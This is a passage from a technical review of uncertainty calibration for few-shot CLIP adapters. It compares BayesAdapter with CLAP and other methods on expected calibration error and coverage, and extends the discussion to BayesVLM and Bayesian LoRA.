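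The two methods also assume very different priors. CLAP's $\lambda_c$ is an average probability, so it can't exceed one, and the prior standard deviation is at least 0.71 per entry and 71 per logit. A classifier with weights drawn from such a prior would predict arbitrary classes with near certainty. BayesAdapter uses $\sigma = 0.01$ for all classes, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 5{,}000$ and gives each logit a prior standard deviation of 1.

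The real difference in strength may be smaller. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues say their formulas omit division by the number of images or classes. If their code averages the NLL over $n$ images but does not divide the penalty by $n$, the effective strength is $n\lambda_c$, which could reach 1,600 with 100 classes and 16 labels each.

### The comparison on 11 datasets

Morales-Álvarez, Christodoulidis and colleagues developed BayesAdapter and tested it against seven other adapters. The datasets range from satellite images in ten classes to ImageNet, which has 1,000. They used 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 labelled images per class, three random seeds and two CLIP image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. They kept each method's settings the same in every experiment and used no validation images.

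Each test covers all classes of a dataset and uses 1,692 to 50,000 images, so ECE is far more reliable here than on a 5-way task. With ten bins and evenly spread confidences, a perfectly calibrated classifier would still have an ECE of about 2.4% on the smallest test set and 0.4% on the largest.

The table shows averages, in percent, over all datasets, numbers of labels and seeds. Coverage is the share of test images classified with at least 99% confidence, and it counts only if at least 99% of those predictions are right.

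| Method | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | ECE, ResNet-50 | ECE, ViT-B/16 | Coverage, ResNet-50 | Coverage, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 70.2 | 6.59 | 5.35 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| CrossModal | 69.0 | 4.61 | 3.89 | 10.1 | 17.3 |
| BayesAdapter | 69.5 | 4.15 | 3.84 | 13.4 | 21.9 |

BayesAdapter had the lowest ECE and the highest coverage with both networks, but was slightly less accurate than CLAP. On satellite images with four labels per class, it classified 10.5% of the test images with at least 99% confidence, and more than 99% of those predictions were correct. CLAP made no predictions at that confidence level.

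CrossModal is calibrated almost as well as BayesAdapter without using a posterior. It trains an ordinary last layer but treats the text vector of each class name as an additional labelled example, so the names enter through the likelihood. With ViT-B/16, its ECE is 0.05 points higher than BayesAdapter's, a difference too small to matter. However, the shared settings did not suit CrossModal on every dataset. On ImageNet with four labels per class, its accuracy was 42%, compared with 60% for zero-shot CLIP.

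### One label per class

ECE depends strongly on the number of labels, which the averages do not show. The next table averages the individual ResNet-50 results over the 11 datasets, with ECE in percent. TaskRes trains a last layer that starts from the text vectors, much like CLAP without the penalty.

| Labels per class | CLAP | TaskRes | CrossModal | BayesAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.98 | 4.96 | 5.15 | 5.96 |
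| 2 | 5.14 | 5.48 | 5.64 | 4.91 |
| 4 | 5.97 | 5.95 | 4.86 | 3.88 |
| 8 | 6.90 | 6.49 | 4.52 | 3.67 |
| 16 | 7.96 | 6.13 | 4.00 | 3.34 |
| 32 | 8.60 | 5.36 | 3.50 | 3.15 |

With one label per class, BayesAdapter is the worst calibrated of the four and less accurate than CLAP (61.8% vs. 63.2%). The training-free version of TIP-Adapter, which stays close to the zero-shot predictions, has the lowest 1-shot ECE of all the methods, at 3.7%. In the 1-shot tests, no method was right often enough at 99% confidence for its coverage to be counted.

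Morales-Álvarez and colleagues explain that BayesAdapter needs more labels because it estimates variances as well as means, and they suggest choosing between CLAP and BayesAdapter based on the number of labels. This is sensible advice, but the need for more labels is a problem for the Bayesian argument. Weights are most uncertain in the 1-shot case, and an exact posterior under a correct prior would be calibrated there without extra labels to estimate its width. Either the prior is wrong for these tasks or the variational fit is poor.

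The ImageNet results support the same conclusion. BayesAdapter's ECE ranges from 4.0 to 6.7% across all label counts, while CLAP's ranges from 0.9 to 2.8%. With up to eight labels per class, BayesAdapter is also less accurate than zero-shot CLIP. A prior width of 0.01 may suit most of the smaller datasets better than it suits ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

### Where the improvement over CLAP comes from

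*BayesAdapter* attributes its better calibration to the posterior, but this is doubtful. CLAP, like CrossModal and TaskRes, was underconfident across the datasets, so improving its calibration requires raising its confidence. With two classes, averaging predictions over a symmetric posterior around the same mean weights can't do that.

A similar limit holds for any number of classes once the confidence is above one half. Let $S = \sum_{j \ne 1} e^{z_j - z_1}$, so that class 1 has probability $1/(1+S)$. A symmetric posterior gives equal weight to a shift of all the logits and to the opposite shift, which change $S$ to $S_+$ and $S_-$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

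$$S_+ S_- \ge S^2,$$

whereas with two classes the product is exactly $S^2$. The average of the two probabilities is therefore no higher than in a two-class problem that starts from the same probability. There, averaging lowers any probability above one half and can't lift a smaller one past one half.

An averaged confidence of 0.99 thus requires at least 0.99 at the mean weights, provided that BayesAdapter uses the sampled vectors as drawn and takes enough samples. BayesAdapter reached this level on 13.4% of the images and CLAP on 7.1%. BayesAdapter's mean weights must then produce such high confidence more often than CLAP's weights do, and averaging at prediction time counteracts the improvement on these images.

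Training on sampled weights could produce such means. Suppose a two-class classifier has a margin of 3 on a support image. The slope of the NLL, which drives the margin wider, is 0.05 at that point. If the logit has a variance of 4, the slope of the expected NLL is 0.13, because some sampled weights classify the image poorly. The mean margin will therefore tend to grow further than in ordinary training. This effect comes from the training objective, so it would remain if a user predicted with the mean weights alone.

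The prior's width is another candidate, since BayesAdapter and CLAP set it very differently. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues varied it by a factor of 10,000 with the ResNet-50. The second column below gives each width in CLAP's terms, and the third gives it in logits.

| Prior standard deviation | Equivalent $\lambda$ | Prior standard deviation of a logit | Accuracy | ECE | Coverage at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
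| 0.0001 | 50,000,000 | 0.01 | 58.7% | 4.55% | 3.1% |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 0.1 | 66.6% | 4.71% | 4.1% |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 1 | 69.4% | 4.17% | 9.2% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 69.1% | 4.37% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 68.7% | 4.79% | 12.0% |

The prior width had a large effect on accuracy but a small one on ECE, which stayed well below CLAP's 6.59% in every row. In the last row, $\lambda$ is within the range that CLAP uses, so a different fixed width doesn't explain the gap between the two methods. However, a low ECE should be interpreted with caution. The narrow prior in the first row leaves almost no uncertainty to average over and keeps the classifier close to zero-shot CLIP, yet its ECE is only 0.4 points above the best.

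The coverage figures also need some caution, because for the same width of 0.01 the ablation gives 9.2% and the main comparison gives 13.4%. If the lower figure is the right one to compare with CLAP's 7.1%, BayesAdapter's advantage falls from 6.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

The prior's width may matter less than how its influence changes with the number of labels. Under a fixed prior, the labels should gradually outweigh the penalty as more are added. But if CLAP's program averages the NLL over the images, the penalty keeps the same relative strength, which is equivalent to narrowing the prior as the training set grows. The results fit this explanation. CLAP and TaskRes have similar ECEs up to eight labels per class, but at 32 labels TaskRes has fallen to 5.4% and CLAP has risen to 8.6%. *BayesAdapter* also attributes the rise to the zero-shot constraint becoming too restrictive, but proposes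 posterior inference as the solution. TaskRes also avoids the rise, without using a posterior.

Two experiments that need little compute would distinguish between these explanations: predicting with BayesAdapter's mean weights instead of sampling, as Wieczorek and colleagues did for whole networks, and training CLAP with a penalty that actually stays fixed as the number of labels grows. The published ablations vary only the prior's width and the number of weight samples per training step. Changing the number of samples from 1 to 10 barely changed the ECE, which stayed between 4.13 and 4.17%.

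### The missing temperature

BayesAdapter's comparison does not include a temperature-scaled classifier, but its appendix tests one correction that needs no labels, sample-adaptive logit scaling (SALS). SALS adjusts the range of each image's logits to match that of the zero-shot prediction. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, by Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, introduced SALS and found that adaptation made CLIP's logits spread too widely when the test images differed from the training images.

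On the 11 datasets, SALS raised the ECE of five of the seven non-Bayesian adapters.

| Method | ECE without SALS | ECE with SALS |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| CrossModal | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| TaskRes | 5.7% | 10.5% |
| TIP-Adapter, untrained version | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| LP++ | 13.8% | 9.9% |

Murugesan and colleagues designed SALS to correct overconfidence under distribution shift. Most of the newer adapters were underconfident here, so narrowing their logits would worsen their calibration. LP++ was the most underconfident of these, and its logits may already have been narrower than zero-shot CLIP's.

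A single temperature looks more promising for CLAP, which is underconfident on all the datasets. A temperature below one, fitted on ten of them, might well improve calibration on the eleventh without breaking the rule against validation images from the target task. Each number of labels would probably need its own temperature, because CLAP's error grows with that number. A lower temperature would also push more predictions above 99% confidence, so BayesAdapter's lead in coverage could shrink.

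Others have tried to build calibration into the adapter's training loss. Lakshmi Narayanan, Machireddy and Krishnan (2025), in *Optimizing Active Learning in Vision-Language Models via Parameter-Efficient Uncertainty Calibration*, study active learning, where the model itself selects which images a person should label next. They note that labels are too scarce there to hold any out. Their loss rewards low entropy on the training images that the model classifies correctly and high entropy on the others. With $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ wrong predictions in a batch of $n$, and $H$ for the entropy of a prediction, it is

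$$\frac{n_-}{n}\;\underset{\text{correct}}{\mathrm{mean}}\bigl[-\log(1-\tanh H)\bigr] + \frac{n_+}{n}\;\underset{\text{wrong}}{\mathrm{mean}}\bigl[-\log \tanh H\bigr].$$

Once the model classifies every training image correctly, the first weight is zero and the second mean covers no images, so the whole term vanishes. The paper reports that mistakes on the training images become rare after a few iterations. A temperature fitted on support images fails for the same reason.

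### Posteriors over other parts of a pretrained model

Unlike BayesAdapter, which places its uncertainty in the class vectors, *Bayes-CAL* places it in the text input (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization*). It gives the adjustable text parameters independent Gaussian posteriors and fits them by variational inference on a few images from several domains, such as photographs and drawings. The aim is to avoid overfitting the training classes, so that the classifier also works on unseen classes and unfamiliar kinds of images.

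The reported results on unseen classes are more stable than those of comparable CLIP methods. But the training loss has two further terms. One makes the text features for the class and those for its surroundings respond to different aspects of an image, and the other favours a classifier that suits all the training domains at once. The better generalisation could come from any of the three changes, and it does not establish better calibration.

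*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) goes further back and treats some of CLIP's pretrained weights as uncertain. The method, BayesVLM, applies a Laplace approximation to a finished model, so it needs no retraining. Both the image vector $g$ and the text vector $h$ then become random, with means $\mu$ and variances $\sigma^2$ for each entry. Seminar slides on the method, *Post Hoc Probabilistic Vision Language Models* (2026), give the resulting mean and variance of their cosine similarity $s$:

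$$\mathbb{E}[s] \approx \frac{\sum_i \mu_{g,i}\,\mu_{h,i}}{\sqrt{A_g A_h}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[s] = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_{g,i}^2(\sigma_{h,i}^2 + \mu_{h,i}^2) + \sigma_{h,i}^2\,\mu_{g,i}^2}{A_g A_h}$$

Here $A_g = \sum_i(\mu_{g,i}^2 + \sigma_{g,i}^2)$, and $A_h$ is the same sum for the text vector. If CLIP multiplies similarities by $t$, the corrected logit of each class is

$$\frac{t\,\mathbb{E}[s]}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,t^2\,\mathrm{Var}[s]}}.$$

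Uncertainty lowers the logit in two ways, by increasing the denominator in $\mathbb{E}[s]$ and by increasing the divisor. Suppose two classes have mean logits of 30 and 25, each with a variance of 4. The divisor is 1.60 for both, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 to 3.1 and the confidence in the first class falls from 0.993 to 0.958.

Unlike BayesAdapter's class variances, this divisor depends on the image as well as the class. CLIP's logits share a large common offset, since similarities between matching and non-matching pairs differ only slightly. The softmax normally cancels this offset, but not when each logit has been divided by a different number. If the mean logits are 30 and 28 with variances of 4 and 3, the corrected logits are 18.7 and 19.0, so the prediction switches to the class with the lower similarity. Temperature scaling cannot change the predicted class. Whether such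 switches help has to be tested experimentally.

The slides compare BayesVLM with plain CLIP, temperature scaling and test-time augmentation on seven datasets, using accuracy, log-likelihood and ECE. The experiment is zero-shot, so the posterior represents the uncertainty in CLIP's weights after pretraining and uses no labelled images of the new classes. BayesVLM can also update the posterior as labels arrive, which it uses for active learning. More recently, Khamisi, Zhang and Al-Habib (2026), in *LiRA-CLIP*, propose posterior predictions for few-shot CLIP that require no training.

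Underconfidence also occurs outside CLIP adapters. Pandey, Pyakurel and Yu found that fine-tuning a small part of large transformer models gave accurate but severely underconfident classifiers, especially with few labels, and they propose a Bayesian method as the remedy. By the inequality above, where the confidence is already above one half, a Bayesian method can raise it only by changing the central prediction, for example through the prior.

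### Low-rank adaptation of language models

For language models, the most common small set of new weights is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + AB$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the rank is 4, $A$ and $B$ together have 8,000 entries, compared with a million in $W$. Bayesian versions of LoRA place a posterior on these entries. Laplace-LoRA first fine-tunes the matrices in the usual way, then fits a Gaussian posterior centered on the result. BLoB learns the means and variances together during fine-tuning.

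The product $AB$ creates a complication that a last layer doesn't have. Doubling every entry of $A$ and halving every entry of $B$ leaves $W'$ unchanged, so both settings have the same likelihood and only the prior can favor one over the other. A Gaussian around one solution covers only a small part of the set of equivalent settings. Gaussian priors on $A$ and $B$ also imply a non-Gaussian prior on $AB$, so the width of the prior is harder to interpret than in CLAP.

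In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) provide a common benchmark for Bayesian adaptation methods on language models that also accept other inputs, such as images. They test several model sizes, datasets and tasks, including active learning, and report both successes and failures of current methods.

Most experiments with Bayesian LoRA use small training sets, but few involve new classes. A typical experiment fine-tunes a language model on hundreds or thousands of multiple-choice questions and then evaluates it on more questions of the same kind. In this setting, it is feasible to train an ensemble of separate adapters or to set aside 100 questions to fit a temperature.
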